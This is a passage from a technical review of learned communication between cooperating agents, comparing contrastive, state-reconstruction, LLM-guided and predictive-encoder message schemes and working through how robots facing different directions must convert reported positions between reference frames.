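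The probe's score for the goal's region may be inflated. Lo and colleagues collected messages from 30 episodes per method and split them at random into training and test sets, apparently by message rather than by episode, so messages from one episode could end up in both sets. Contrastive training makes messages from the same episode alike, so the probe could locate the goal by matching a test message to training messages from its episode. Assigning each episode entirely to one set would prevent this.

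In another measurement, which doesn't depend on the split, Lo and colleagues compared messages sent when the goal was in one corner with messages sent when it was further along the diagonal. Similarity fell steadily with distance for CACL but not for the autoencoder. This supports their view that the messages encode location, but it raises the question of how the sender knows the location, since a 3-by-3 patch from the middle of the grid gives little indication of where it lies.

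### What contrastive training may discard

The contrastive loss is least helpful when one agent knows something the others don't, which is also when communication is most valuable. If one robot has turned the corner and sees rubble while its teammate sees only wall, the loss treats their messages as a positive pair and trains them to be similar. Encoding the rubble would make the first robot's message less like its teammate's, so the loss discourages it.

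Training can still favor encoding the rubble, because the robot's own messages from nearby steps are also positives and show the same rubble. If few other episodes contain rubble in that corridor, encoding it also helps distinguish this episode from the others. The details most likely to be lost are short-lived or common to many episodes, such as "I am about to turn left". An autoencoder would keep such a detail if it took up enough of the picture. Lo and colleagues did not test for this loss directly, though the weaker result from the visibility probe is consistent with it.

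### A contrastive system without a channel

Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, extended contrastive training to robots that pick up and deliver goods in a simulated warehouse. They keep a cross-agent contrastive loss and add four others:

- **Neighbourhood consistency.** A message should stay close to the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and away from stored older codes. This discourages large jumps after small changes in the input.
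- **Temporal prediction.** A message should help to pick out the same agent's latent vector a few steps later from a set of alternatives.
- **Prototypes.** Training pulls each message towards one of a limited set of learned vectors, so that recurring events such as a blocked aisle get a reusable code.
- **Invariance.** Several smaller terms keep the code steady over time and when noise disturbs the observation.

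The cross-agent loss has a weight of 1.0, and the others have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order listed.

In Find-Goal, SCALE-COMM's teams took about 120 steps, compared with about 175 for CACL and 215 for the autoencoder. Adding DIAL's gradients to CACL cut its time to about 140 steps in these runs, whereas Lo and colleagues had found no gain from the same combination on this task. Reward gradients may therefore be less harmful to self-supervised messages than the earlier experiments suggested, at least on this task.

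We can learn little about communication from these results, however. Abouelyazid and Hammad write that their system "does not perform explicit runtime message passing between agents". They define the policy's input as a latent vector computed from the agent's own observation and a weighted average of descriptions of the delivery tasks the agent could take on. Neither part includes anything from a teammate. Training uses teammates' codes, but the trained agent acts without them, so a corruption test would have no messages to replace.

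The comparison therefore shows that aligning agents' codes can improve how each agent interprets its own observation. The paper defines the policy only for the warehouse. If the same design applies in the benchmark games, a team without a communication channel beat teams with one, presumably because each agent perceived or searched better.

In the warehouse, three robots trained with SCALE-COMM made 37.2 deliveries per episode. Robots with encoders from three general-purpose self-supervised methods made between 35.1 and 35.3, with standard deviations of 2 to 3. SCALE-COMM took 77% longer to run on average than those methods. Code quality hardly predicted the number of deliveries. A probe identified the type of task with 90.5% accuracy from one general-purpose method's codes and 37.7% from another's, yet the robots using them made 35.1 and 35.2 deliveries, respectively.

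### Receivers that rebuild the state

In the second approach, most of the learning happens in the receiver. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* that agents learn inefficiently when they receive several raw messages and must learn from reward alone what matters in them. Their method, MASIA, trains the receiver to combine the messages into a description of the whole state.

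Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, an extended version of the work, describe one time step as follows:

1. Each agent broadcasts its full observation.
2. Each agent passes all the observations through an encoder that the whole team shares. Attention layers relate the observations to one another, and the encoder outputs eight numbers per agent, which together form a vector $z$.
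3. A small "focusing network" looks at the agent's own observation and computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every number in $z$. The agent multiplies $z$ by these weights, which lets it ignore distant events.
4. The agent's Q-network takes in its own observation and the weighted $z$, and the agent picks the action with the highest value.

Since all agents run the same encoder on the same observations, they all compute the same $z$. Only the weights differ.

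Two extra losses train the encoder alongside reward. For the first, a decoder $g$ estimates the true state $s$ from $z$, with loss $\|g(z) - s\|^2$. The autoencoder's loss has a similar form, but its target is an agent's observation instead of the true state. For the second, another network predicts $z$ one and two steps ahead from the current $z$ and all the agents' actions. The decoder and the predictor are needed only during training.

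MASIA does not reduce the amount of data sent between agents, because they transmit complete observations and the receivers compress them only after they arrive. Agents also act on these observations in the same step they receive them, so the method assumes communication without delay.

### The same information, processed differently

The most informative baseline is FullComm, whose agents receive the same observations as MASIA's agents but feed them directly into the Q-network. An ideal receiver would perform equally well with either method, so a difference in performance shows how well real receivers can use those observations.

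Guan and colleagues compared them on several tasks, including offline versions in which agents learn only from recorded play. The table gives success rates for agents that learned from recordings of well-trained teams. In Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment as the rest of their group. In the StarCraft task, a scout sees an enemy that ten other units must find and destroy. In the foraging task, ten agents collect food together on a large grid.

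| Task | No messages | FullComm | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two groups | 0.4% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| StarCraft, scout and ten units | 9.3% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Foraging, 20-by-20 grid | 44.9% | 42.9% | 54.7% |
| Traffic Junction, medium | 87.9% | 15.8% | 88.6% |

In Hallway, the observations contain almost nothing irrelevant, and FullComm worked as well as MASIA. In Traffic Junction, raw observations from other cars greatly reduced performance, and MASIA only restored it to the level reached without messages. Standard deviations in the last three rows are mostly between 10 and 25 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of real differences.

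Processing the messages mattered more when the recordings showed mediocre play. In that case, MASIA succeeded 81.9% of the time on the same Hallway task, compared with 38.6% for FullComm.

This agrees with a preliminary experiment, in which agents without communication learned Traffic Junction better when they could see only the neighbouring cells than when they could see the whole map.

The state-reconstruction loss accounts for only part of MASIA's advantage over FullComm, because MASIA also has attention layers and the focusing network. When Guan and colleagues removed both extra losses and kept the rest, agents learned Hallway more slowly, and some runs failed to solve the two-group version within two million samples.

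### What the true state adds, and what it costs

A state usually lists positions on a common map, while observations often give them relative to the observer. Training a receiver to output the state therefore gives all agents one frame of reference.

Suppose a scout is equally likely to be at $x = 10$ or $x = 20$, and reports an enemy 3 units to its right. An autoencoder trained on the scout's view can reproduce that view exactly from the message "+3". A decoder trained on the state must predict the enemy's map position, which could be 13 or 23. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is 18, which gives a squared error of 25 in either case. Including the scout's position in the message could reduce this error to zero, so the state loss penalises leaving it out, while the autoencoder's loss does not.

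Training this way requires the true state. A simulator already has it, and MASIA's agents don't use it after training. Training on physical robots would require something like the overhead cameras from the building-search example. Contrastive training doesn't need the true state, but it doesn't specify which frame agents should use.

Receivers may also have trouble on new maps. A receiver that learned to locate teammates by the shape of one map's cliffs would be unable to use that cue on a map with different cliffs.

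In MASIA, the state loss also can't improve the messages, because senders transmit fixed observations. If these omit the scout's position, the loss stays high and the receiver can only make its best guess. A system could instead use the same error to change what the scout sends.

### A language model chooses what to send

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a large language model. Their system, LMAC, asks the model to write a short Python program that selects or computes values from the agents' observations and sends them as messages. The model works only before reinforcement learning begins, in three rounds:

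1. It reads a description of the task and of what each number in the state and the observations stands for, then writes a first program that sends only what seems essential.
2. A decoder learns from 5,000 recorded episodes to estimate the state from one agent's history and incoming messages. For each number in the state, the system counts how often each agent's estimate falls within a set margin of the truth. The language model sees these recovery rates and revises the program to raise them.
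3. The system repeats the test and reports how much recovery rates vary between agents. The model then revises the program again so that no agent is left far behind.

With GPT-4.1, the whole process costs about 23 cents per run. Training the decoders takes about 27 minutes.

The StarCraft task with the scout shows what the revisions do. The scout is an Overseer, and the other ten units are Banelings, which have to find and attack the enemy together. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the Overseer, which was not enough because the Banelings did not know where the Overseer was. In a published sample of the recovery rates, the Banelings shown could recover the Overseer's horizontal coordinate 56 to 65% of the time, compared with 95% for the Overseer itself.

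The second program added cues to the Overseer's position, including its recent history. The third added labels for the teammates that each agent could see and a fixed anchor point centred on the Overseer, which gave every receiver the same origin. The first message lacked an origin, but it did not need a rotation because units in this game measure offsets along the same map axes.

Anchoring on the Overseer makes the receivers agree with one another, but that alone doesn't give them the Overseer's position on the map. Bae and colleagues say that the raw observations contain no absolute positions. The decoder must therefore infer them from indirect evidence, presumably past movements and which directions the cliffs leave open.

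The messages come from readable code, so researchers can find out what each number means without a probe, but they still need to test whether receivers use it.

### How close LMAC comes to full information

LMAC's receivers pass each message and their own history through a learned encoder. The encoder is trained to recover the true state and to predict which parts of its estimate are reliable. Another loss penalizes changes in the latent vector when it is decoded and encoded again, which makes the vector less likely to keep information that the decoder can't use.

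Bae and colleagues tested how much of LMAC's benefit came from its messages by replacing them with those of two earlier methods while keeping the receiver's training. On the Overseer task, LMAC won 96.2% of games with its own messages and 59.0% and 25.2% with the replacements. The earlier methods won 56.1% and 22.5% in their original form. LMAC's receiver training therefore added only about three points to each, and most of LMAC's advantage came from the choice of message content.

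The benefit of good message content still depended on the receiver. Averaged over four StarCraft maps, the full system won 68.5% of games with the first program, 77.8% with the second and 82.9% with the third. Removing the re-encoding loss from the final system lowered its win rate to 66.5%, slightly below the full system's rate with the first, unrevised program.

Bae and colleagues also trained agents that received the true state while playing, to estimate the best achievable performance. LMAC performed almost as well as these agents on the StarCraft maps and in a foraging game, and better than them in a football simulator. The table gives win rates for three armies of five units on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft tests that randomises units and starting positions. MAIC is the strongest of the earlier communication methods on average. All figures are averages over five runs.

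| What agents received | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| All raw observations (FullComm) | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| MASIA | 54.7% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| MAIC | 63.8% | 51.9% | 38.6% |
| The true state | 64.8% | 56.4% | 40.1% |
| LMAC | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |

LMAC scores 2 to 3 points higher than the agents given the true state, but the standard deviations are about as large, so the two are best treated as equal. The true-state agents' score isn't really an upper bound, because they received the state as a long list of numbers, without LMAC's encoder and extra losses. A fairer comparison would pass the true state through the same encoder.

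FullComm did far worse than sending nothing, as it did in Traffic Junction, an easier test. MASIA also fell below the silent team with two of the armies and roughly matched it with the third. MASIA's state loss did not make raw observations useful in these games, perhaps because the units and positions changed every time. Messages could help only to a limited extent in these games, since even the true state added only 3 to 8 points to the silent team's win rate.

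LMAC uses the true state both to test the messages and to train the receiver. Its performance depended little on the quality of the recorded episodes. When Bae and colleagues used episodes from agents that acted at random, the win rate on the Overseer task was 95.7%. On another map, where three Banelings have to strike at once, agents using programs written for the original layout won 75.2% of games under the original conditions, 73.4% after the starting positions changed, and 74.2% with shorter sight.

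The method requires someone to specify what the numbers in an observation mean. Even a simplified prompt for the language model labeled the blocks of numbers describing enemies, allies and the agent itself. A camera frame has no such labels, and Bae and colleagues leave images to future work. A robot with only a camera would first need a vision system to turn pixels into named objects and positions.

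## Directions and positions when sender and receiver face different ways

The StarCraft units guided by LMAC shared map axes, but robots that turn each have their own axes, so a receiver has to correct a sender's report for differences in both position and heading.

### The change of frame

Let the first axis of each robot's frame point ahead and the second point left. On the map, $x$ increases to the east and $y$ to the north. A heading $\theta$ is the angle from east, measured anticlockwise, and the matrix

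$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates a vector by that angle. If the sender is at position $t_s$ with heading $\theta_s$, a point at $p_s$ in its frame is at $R(\theta_s)p_s + t_s$ on the map. To express this point in the receiver's frame, we subtract the receiver's position $t_r$ and undo its heading $\theta_r$:

$$p_r = R(\theta_r)^{\top}\big[R(\theta_s)\,p_s + t_s - t_r\big].$$

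The transpose $R(\theta_r)^{\top}$ rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction.

Suppose the sender is at (2, 3), faces east and sees a hazard 2 ahead and 1 to the left, so $p_s = (2, 1)$. The hazard is at (4, 4) on the map. The receiver is at (2, 8) and faces south. The hazard is 4 south and 2 east of the receiver, which is 4 ahead and 2 to its left, so $p_r = (4, 2)$.

If the receiver interprets (2, 1) relative to its own position and heading, it places the hazard 2 south and 1 east of itself, at (3, 6). It then steers around an empty spot 2.2 units from the real hazard.

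Correcting only half of the mismatch can increase the error. If the receiver starts from the sender's position but keeps its own axes, it places the hazard at (3, 1), which is 3.2 units off. If it uses the sender's axes but starts from its own position, it places the hazard at (4, 9), which is 5 units off and behind the receiver. The uncorrected reading is closer because its two errors partly cancel. A team's performance could therefore fall when its messages start to include the sender's position, even though a full correction requires it.

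When both robots have the same heading, the receiver misplaces every hazard by $t_r - t_s$, which is small if the robots are close together. The error from a difference in heading instead grows with the hazard's distance. A 90-degree difference displaces a hazard 2 metres away by 2.8 metres and one 10 metres away by 14 metres.

The receiver doesn't need a map to make the correction. Multiplying out the formula gives

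$$p_r = R(\theta_s - \theta_r)\,p_s + R(\theta_r)^{\top}(t_s - t_r),$$

which depends only on the difference in heading and on where the sender is in the receiver's frame. These are three numbers in total. In the example, the sender is 5 ahead of the receiver and faces the receiver's left. Rotating (2, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2), and adding (5, 0) gives (4, 2), as before. A receiver that can see its teammate could in principle read all three numbers from its own camera.

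The receiver would still have to learn how to combine them with the message. In the example of the two robots at the barrier with two openings, let $s$ be $+1$ if the sender reports its left opening blocked and $-1$ if it reports the right one. Let $h$ be $+1$ if the robots face the same way and $-1$ if they face each other. The blocked opening is on the receiver's left when $sh = +1$ and on its right when $sh = -1$.

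A weighted sum $as + bh + c$ can't separate these cases. It would have to be positive for both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and adding those two values gives $2c > 0$. It would also have to be negative for both $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which gives $2c < 0$. A network with a hidden layer can compute the product, but learning it from reward may be slow. If all four cases are equally likely, knowing only $s$ or only $h$ doesn't help the receiver choose the right action. The small game that Foerster and colleagues used to explain RIAL's failures has the same structure.

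### What no decoder can recover

A better encoder can't make up for missing pose information. Suppose the message depends only on the sender's current view, so $m = f(o_s)$. Let $x$ be everything else the receiver can use, including its own observation and memory. The receiver then estimates the hazard's position as $g(m, x)$ for some function $g$.

Suppose the sender's view $o_s$ and $x$ are the same in two situations, A and B, but the sender's pose differs. Since $f$ gets the same input in both, it produces the same message. The receiver's network then also gets the same input in both, so it must give the same estimate. If the correct answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ differ, the estimate is wrong in at least one situation.

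If A and B are equally likely, the receiver can be right at most half the time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the receiver would use the same probabilities in both situations. If it minimises the expected squared distance to the hazard, its best guess is the midpoint between $y_A$ and $y_B$, with an expected squared error of $\|y_A - y_B\|^2/4$.

For example, let A be the situation above, and let B be the same except that the sender faces north. The sender again sees a hazard 2 ahead and 1 to the left, but this hazard is at (1, 5). For the receiver, still at (2, 8) and facing south, the hazard is 3 ahead and 1 to the right. If the receiver can see neither the sender nor the hazard, it can't tell A from B. Its best guess is 3.5 ahead and 0.5 to the left, which is 1.6 units off in both cases.

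The proof holds for every $f$, including one that transmits the whole picture. Even if an autoencoder had zero reconstruction loss and the receiver had a copy of the decoder, the reconstructed picture would be the same in A and B.

To tell the situations apart, the receiver needs information about the sender's pose. This can come from the message, from the receiver's own observation or from memory, such as having seen the sender a moment ago. If the sender's pose never changes, the receiver can also learn it during training. This may be why Yoshida and Taniguchi's digging task worked with a sender that stayed in one place.

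The proof also requires the two views to be exactly the same. If every room in a building looks different, a receiver that knows the building can work out where the sender is from a picture of the room, but it can't use a picture to distinguish between two identical stretches of corridor.

A fuller message can also help when the two robots' views overlap. If both see the same chair and doorway, a receiver with both views could work out the robots' relative pose from these landmarks. This doesn't contradict the proof, because moving the sender would change how its view relates to the receiver's.

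Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *MaRiO*, tested 23 multimodal language models on a related problem. Each model received complete pictures of one scene from two or three agents, without the camera poses, and answered multiple-choice questions that required combining them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, answered 55.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.2% for people and 23.9% for random choice. Accuracy improved as the number of shared landmarks rose from very few, but fell in cluttered scenes, where there were more ways to match the pictures wrongly.

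These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the people also got about a quarter of the answers wrong, even with the full pictures to look at. A receiver that gets a short latent vector has much less information to compare with its own view.

### Robots that invented words for left and right

*Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language* (Steels and Loetzsch, 2008) isolated the mismatch between sender's and receiver's frames of reference in an experiment with two Sony AIBO robot dogs. The robots walked around until both could see a ball and each other. An experimenter then pushed the ball, and one robot described the ball's movement to the other in words the robots had invented.

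The sender first looked for a category, such as "ends on the right", that distinguished this movement from earlier ones. It then sent the word it associated most strongly with that category, or made one up. The receiver looked up the word and checked whether the meaning fit what it had seen. After a success, both raised the scores of the words and categories they had used, and after a failure they lowered them. The robots had no neural networks and started without any words.

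Steels and Loetzsch ran the same learning rules under three conditions, with 10 runs of 5,000 games reported for the first:

- **One camera.** Sender and receiver used the same robot's camera, so they had identical views. Success quickly rose to 90%, with about ten words per agent.
- **Two cameras, no change of frame.** Each robot used its own camera and interpreted every word from its own viewpoint. Success stayed below 10%.
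- **Two cameras, with a change of frame.** Each robot also estimated where the other one was and calculated how the scene would look from there. Success returned to 90%.

Two cameras also measure the same ball slightly differently, which could have caused some of the failures in the second condition. But the third condition succeeded despite the same measurement differences and additional errors in estimating the other robot's position, so the difference in viewpoint is the better explanation.

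The 90% figure overstates how well the robots agreed on meanings, because a game counted as a success whenever the receiver found an interpretation that fit. In one published game, the sender meant "moves rightward" and the receiver understood "ends right". A receiver that can try two viewpoints also has two chances to find an interpretation that fits, though this is unlikely to explain a rise from under 10% to 90%.

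In the third condition, the words did not indicate whose viewpoint the sender had used, so the receiver had to try both. Steels and Loetzsch then made the viewpoint part of the meaning. The robots invented separate words for "from my side" and "from your side", and receivers needed far fewer extra changes of viewpoint. The robots succeeded somewhat less often at first because they had more words to agree on.

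Such a word specifies which frame to use but not where the sender is, which the receiver had to determine with its own camera. The robots' program included the change of frame, so the experiment shows that the change was necessary here, but not that agents can learn it.

### Do FindGoal's agents know where they are?

Of the three tasks that Lin and colleagues used to test the autoencoder, only FindGoal requires agents to interpret a position seen from elsewhere, because a useful message has to tell a teammate where to go. The other two tasks involve facts that are the same for every receiver, such as that a photograph shows a frog or that a red door is open.

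At the start of each episode, the program places the goal, the obstacles and the three agents at random. Each agent sees a 7-by-7 area that extends three cells in each direction. If the goal appears two cells to the right of the sender and one cell up, the sender's autoencoder can encode this offset perfectly, but the sender could have the same view from many parts of the map.

The mismatch is probably only a shift in position, without rotation. Lin and colleagues list the moves as up, right, down, left and stay, so the agents apparently don't turn. If the views also keep a fixed orientation, the formula reduces to $p_r = p_s + t_s - t_r$. MarlGrid, the grid world from which FindGoal was adapted, may have worked differently. The documentation of EnvPool, a package that reimplements MarlGrid, lists actions for turning and moving forward and describes a view that rotates with the agent.

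Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 49 cells in the view, which takes 5.6 bits, or any of the 225 cells on the map, which takes 7.8. But the encoder can send the goal's map position only if its input reveals where the sender is.

Lin and colleagues describe two inputs to each agent, an image and the incoming messages, and never mention coordinates. The agents therefore probably lacked them, but this isn't certain, because grid-world software often makes coordinates optional. In marl-minigrid, a related library, an agent's position and orientation are optional parts of its observation. EnvPool returns them separately from the observation. The environment code that Lin and colleagues released with the paper would show which inputs their agents received.

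Some other papers state the frame of reference explicitly. In the grid world of *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent observes its own absolute coordinates and those of any goal or teammate within range. A sender can therefore give a goal's coordinates, and they will refer to the same cell for every receiver.

Even if FindGoal's agents received coordinates, their messages might not contain them, because the communication autoencoder takes in only the image features. Coordinates that went straight to the policy network would help an agent interpret the messages it received but would be missing from the ones it sent.

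#### What the view itself gives away

Even without coordinates, the sender's view can reveal its position when it includes the edge of the map. For example, an agent two cells from the left edge can see that it is in the third column. If the image marks the edges and agents can occupy any cell of the 15-by-15 map, an agent can see an edge from 6 of the 15 positions along each axis. The view therefore reveals both coordinates in 36 of the 225 cells (16%), only one in 48%, and neither in 36%.

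Because its policy is recurrent, the receiver could observe an edge once and then keep track of its own moves. The sender can't use such a memory to produce its message, so the message can't include a position the sender worked out earlier.

If the images show teammates, a receiver might also see the sender, and could then add the reported offset to the sender's position in its own view. But the agents would have to be within three cells of each other along both axes, and at that distance the receiver is often close to seeing the goal on its own.

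The teams with autoencoder messages finished FindGoal much faster than the silent teams, so the messages helped. They may have conveyed the goal's location in the cases above, or something less specific that improved the search, but the finishing times don't show which.

The probes of Lo and colleagues, which often recovered the goal's region from autoencoder messages, don't settle the question either. On a map of the original size, their agents would see no edge in their 3-by-3 view from 169 of the 225 cells. The agents may have had another source of position information, but the obstacles could also explain the result. Obstacles stay in place during an episode, so the cells around the goal form a recognisable pattern. If the training and test sets shared episodes, the probe could have matched this pattern to a region without any general way to read positions.

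A more direct test would move the sender and everything it sees to another part of the map and leave the receiver in place. If the sender's message stays the same, the message describes only what the sender sees. If the receiver also heads for the same place as before, it is using the message without accounting for the sender's position.

### A guide with a map

Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, studied directions in a more realistic setting. Their task, CoMON, takes place in 3D scans of real buildings. A navigator with a colour and depth camera has to find coloured cylinders in a given order. It is given the next cylinder to find but has no map. A second agent, the guide, has no body. It has a map of free space and all the cylinders, as well as the navigator's position and heading, but isn't given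 the cylinder the navigator needs.

At each step, the agents exchange messages twice. Then the navigator moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees or declares that it has found the cylinder. A wrong declaration ends the episode.

Patel and colleagues compared two types of message. An unstructured message is two real numbers, as in the continuous version of DIAL. A structured message is a pair of weights on two learned words, and the receiver uses these weights to average its own vectors for the words. Since the weights sum to 1, a structured message has only one free number. The agents trained on episodes with three cylinders.

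The table gives results for 1,000 test episodes of each length. Progress is the share of cylinders found. The last column also accounts for how direct the route was.

| What the navigator had | Progress, one cylinder | Progress, three cylinders | Progress weighted by path, three cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56% | 26% | 16% |
| Random unstructured messages | 59% | 28% | 18% |
| Random structured messages | 50% | 24% | 16% |
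| Unstructured messages | 87% | 63% | 39% |
| Structured messages | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| The map itself | 89% | 70% | 52% |

The random messages serve as a corruption test. For the unstructured type, Patel and colleagues gave them the same mean and variance as the real messages, so their values were not far outside the receiver's usual range. Performance still fell to about the level of a navigator without a guide, so the agents clearly relied on the content of the messages.

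With structured messages, the team found as many cylinders as a single agent that had the map, and its routes were nearly as direct. However, the single agent is not a true upper bound, because it made less progress than the team on episodes with five cylinders. The single agent made 26% progress, while the team's figure is reported inconsistently, as 35% in the appendix and 52% in the main text.

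#### What the messages contained

The first message mostly encodes which cylinder the navigator needs. A linear probe identified the correct colour out of eight 69.7% of the time from the two numbers of an unstructured message. The structured message only separated red, white and black from the other five colours.

This crude code affected the guide's replies. In episodes with two cylinders, the guide could tell which one the navigator wanted only if the cylinders' colours fell into different groups. When they did, a classifier could predict the guide's reply from the current cylinder's location 84% of the time. When both colours were in the same group, accuracy fell to 76%.

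The guide's second message encodes roughly where the cylinder is from the navigator's viewpoint. A linear probe on the unstructured version sorted the angle between the cylinder and the navigator's heading into four ranges, from straight ahead to directly behind. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Patel and colleagues did not test left against right with this probe because the messages looked much the same for both sides. The side did appear in the guide's first message, at least in episodes with one cylinder. One number in that message tracked whether the cylinder was to the left, and the other tracked whether it was to the right. A probe with eight ranges around the full circle reached 51% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for chance.

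The structured replies fell into three groups, which roughly meant "behind you or out of view", "close in front" and "further ahead". The navigator moved forward 63% of the time and turned 37% of the time after "further ahead", compared with 44% and 55% after "behind you or out of view". These choices fit the meanings, but the messages may not have caused them, because a navigator may also go forward when it sees a cylinder ahead.

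Two further tests suggest that the navigator uses its camera once it sees a cylinder, and Patel and colleagues concluded that it then ignores the guide. Overall performance did not change when they randomized the guide's messages only while the current cylinder was visible. When they added a wrong cylinder to the building but not to the guide's map, progress dropped to 29% and the path-weighted score to 7%.

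The first test supports this conclusion more directly. A wrong cylinder can ruin an episode if the navigator trusts its camera once and makes a false declaration, so the large drop doesn't show that it consistently ignores the guide. Still, the tests together suggest that most of the benefit comes when the cylinder is out of sight and the navigator depends on the guide for the direction to turn.

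#### Who changed the frame

The guide's directions were useful because they were already in the navigator's frame. This alignment came from ordinary code rather than from learning. Before the guide's network receives the map, the code cuts out a 45-by-45-cell square around the navigator and rotates it to match the navigator's heading. For each map location $w$, it computes $R(\theta_r)^{\top}(w - t_r)$, the last part of the change-of-frame formula.

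The network therefore always receives the map in the navigator's frame. A cylinder behind the navigator always appears in the same part of the square, whatever the navigator's compass heading. The guide has no other directions to report, so the probes unsurprisingly found directions relative to the navigator.

The navigator learned to ask for a cylinder. The guide learned to pick out that cylinder's direction and compress it into one or two numbers, which the navigator learned to turn into movement. So CoMON shows that a very short message can guide a receiver well if the sender starts with a description in the receiver's frame.

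Patel and colleagues also ran preliminary trials without telling the guide where the navigator was. The agents did not reach meaningful performance or develop a communication strategy. The paper gives no scores, number of runs or training times for these trials. Patel and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty was localisation, working out the navigator's position and heading on the map from its camera images. They avoided this problem in the main experiments by giving the guide the navigator's position and heading.

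The failure is consistent with the limit proved above but doesn't demonstrate it, because the navigator could describe its surroundings and the guide could look for a matching place on the map. This might well work in a building with distinctive rooms.

The agents' design would have made this hard, though. In the published system, only the navigator has a recurrent network, which runs after the agents exchange messages. The navigator's messages therefore draw on its current image and goal but not its memory, and the guide keeps no memory between steps. If the preliminary trials used the same networks, the guide had to locate the navigator from a single image compressed into a very short message. It might then have been unable to tell two similar corridors apart, even if the navigator had just left a room that would have shown which one it was in.

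Without the pose, the code also couldn't crop and rotate the map, so the guide's network presumably had to process a larger map in a fixed orientation. This may have made learning harder for reasons unrelated to communication.

A third version of the task would help to separate these causes. The guide would get the whole unrotated map, with the navigator's position and heading given as numbers, so it would have to learn the change of frame but not locate the navigator. If it succeeded, localisation would be the main obstacle in the preliminary trials. If it failed, the rotation or the larger map would be enough to explain the failure. Patel and colleagues do not report such a version.

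Another option is to teach the change of frame separately. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes agents with a module that learns to translate egocentric views into a map-based frame before the agents train together, so they don't have to discover the translation from the team's reward.

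## A robot that broadcasts its own visual code, with its position attached

CoMON's guide could give useful directions because ordinary code had already rotated the map to match the navigator's heading. Wang and colleagues make no such correction. Their sender broadcasts the latent vector it computes from its own camera image and two numbers for its position, and the receiver must learn from reward how to use both.

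In Wang and colleagues' task, a barrier with two corridors divides a walled arena. Each episode, the simulator randomly places a hazard slab in one corridor. A robot called the navigator has to reach a goal on the far side and loses reward for crossing the slab. A second robot, the scout, stands still where it can see which corridor has the slab. The navigator can't see the slab when it has to choose a corridor. Wang and colleagues checked this by counting pixels, after ten pixels of the slab had been visible in the navigator's image in an earlier layout.

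The arena has two versions. One is a gridworld with half-metre cells and five discrete actions. The other is a physics simulation with rendered camera images, in which the navigator sets its forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second.

### An encoder trained to predict its own next vector

The encoder $E$ is a small convolutional network that turns a picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the predictor $P$, receives this latent vector and the robot's action $a_t$, and estimates the latent vector of the next picture. In outline, training minimises

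$$\|P(E(o_t), a_t) - \bar E(o_{t+1})\|^2,$$

where $\bar E$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It doesn't have to redraw the next picture, so it can ignore details such as the grain of a wall.

As with Lin and colleagues' learned target, an encoder that gave every picture the same vector would make this loss zero. Two additional terms prevent that. One penalises numbers in the vector that hardly vary from picture to picture, and the other penalises numbers that vary together.

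Wang and colleagues trained the encoder on 204,800 pictures from robots moving at random, without labels or rewards. They then tested it with probes. A linear probe correctly classified whether the hazard was in view 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for always giving the more common answer. They then froze the encoder and copied it to both robots.

As with the autoencoder, the messages carry information before the receiver has learned to decode them, so the receiver can start learning from them in the first episode.

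Shared weights are meant to prevent code mismatch, which would otherwise be a problem even for predictive encoders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Social-JEPA* that separately trained predictive encoders produce vectors that differ by a roughly linear map. But the robot experiment barely tests the benefit of sharing weights, because there is only one sender, and a receiver could learn that sender's code even if its own encoder were different.

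### Facts that a frozen encoder may lack

Training on reward cannot recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, shows how an encoder trained on prediction can discard such information. Small synthetic images contained a patch that took one of two values at random at every step, on a background that changed predictably. The patch determined which action earned a reward. A linear probe recovered the patch's value 51% of the time from the predictive encoder's vectors, about the same as guessing, and 100% of the time from those of an encoder trained on reconstruction. Enlarging the predictive encoder's vector from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy to only 56%.

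Unpredictable facts aren't always lost, however. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give the example of a traffic light that changes at random but whose current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride. They prove that, for a given capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features whose current values together carry the most information about that set's next values. The encoder can therefore keep the light's colour because it helps predict what the cyclist does.

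The slab should be easier to keep than either the patch or the light. It is placed in a random corridor but stays there for the whole episode, so a robot that sees it now can usually predict where it will appear in the next picture. A door that people kept opening and closing would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues also trained the encoder with a reconstruction loss that gives some classes of content more weight than others. They say they "found [it] necessary in the gridworld" and carried it forward, but don't explain why it was necessary. Perhaps the slab filled so few cells that the encoder could predict most of the scene well without representing the slab. Because the encoder was trained with both losses, its success can't be credited to prediction alone. They don't report a comparison with an encoder trained only on reconstruction, which would show how much the predictive loss contributes.

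#### Letting the receiver shape the message

Other researchers keep the pretrained vision network but train the message. *Be My Eye* (2026) argues that generic visual features can preserve a scene's appearance but omit the information a partner needs. Its robots first learn to compress what they see, using a predictive loss that gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to their instructions. The receiver's action error then passes back into the sender's encoder and refines the message.

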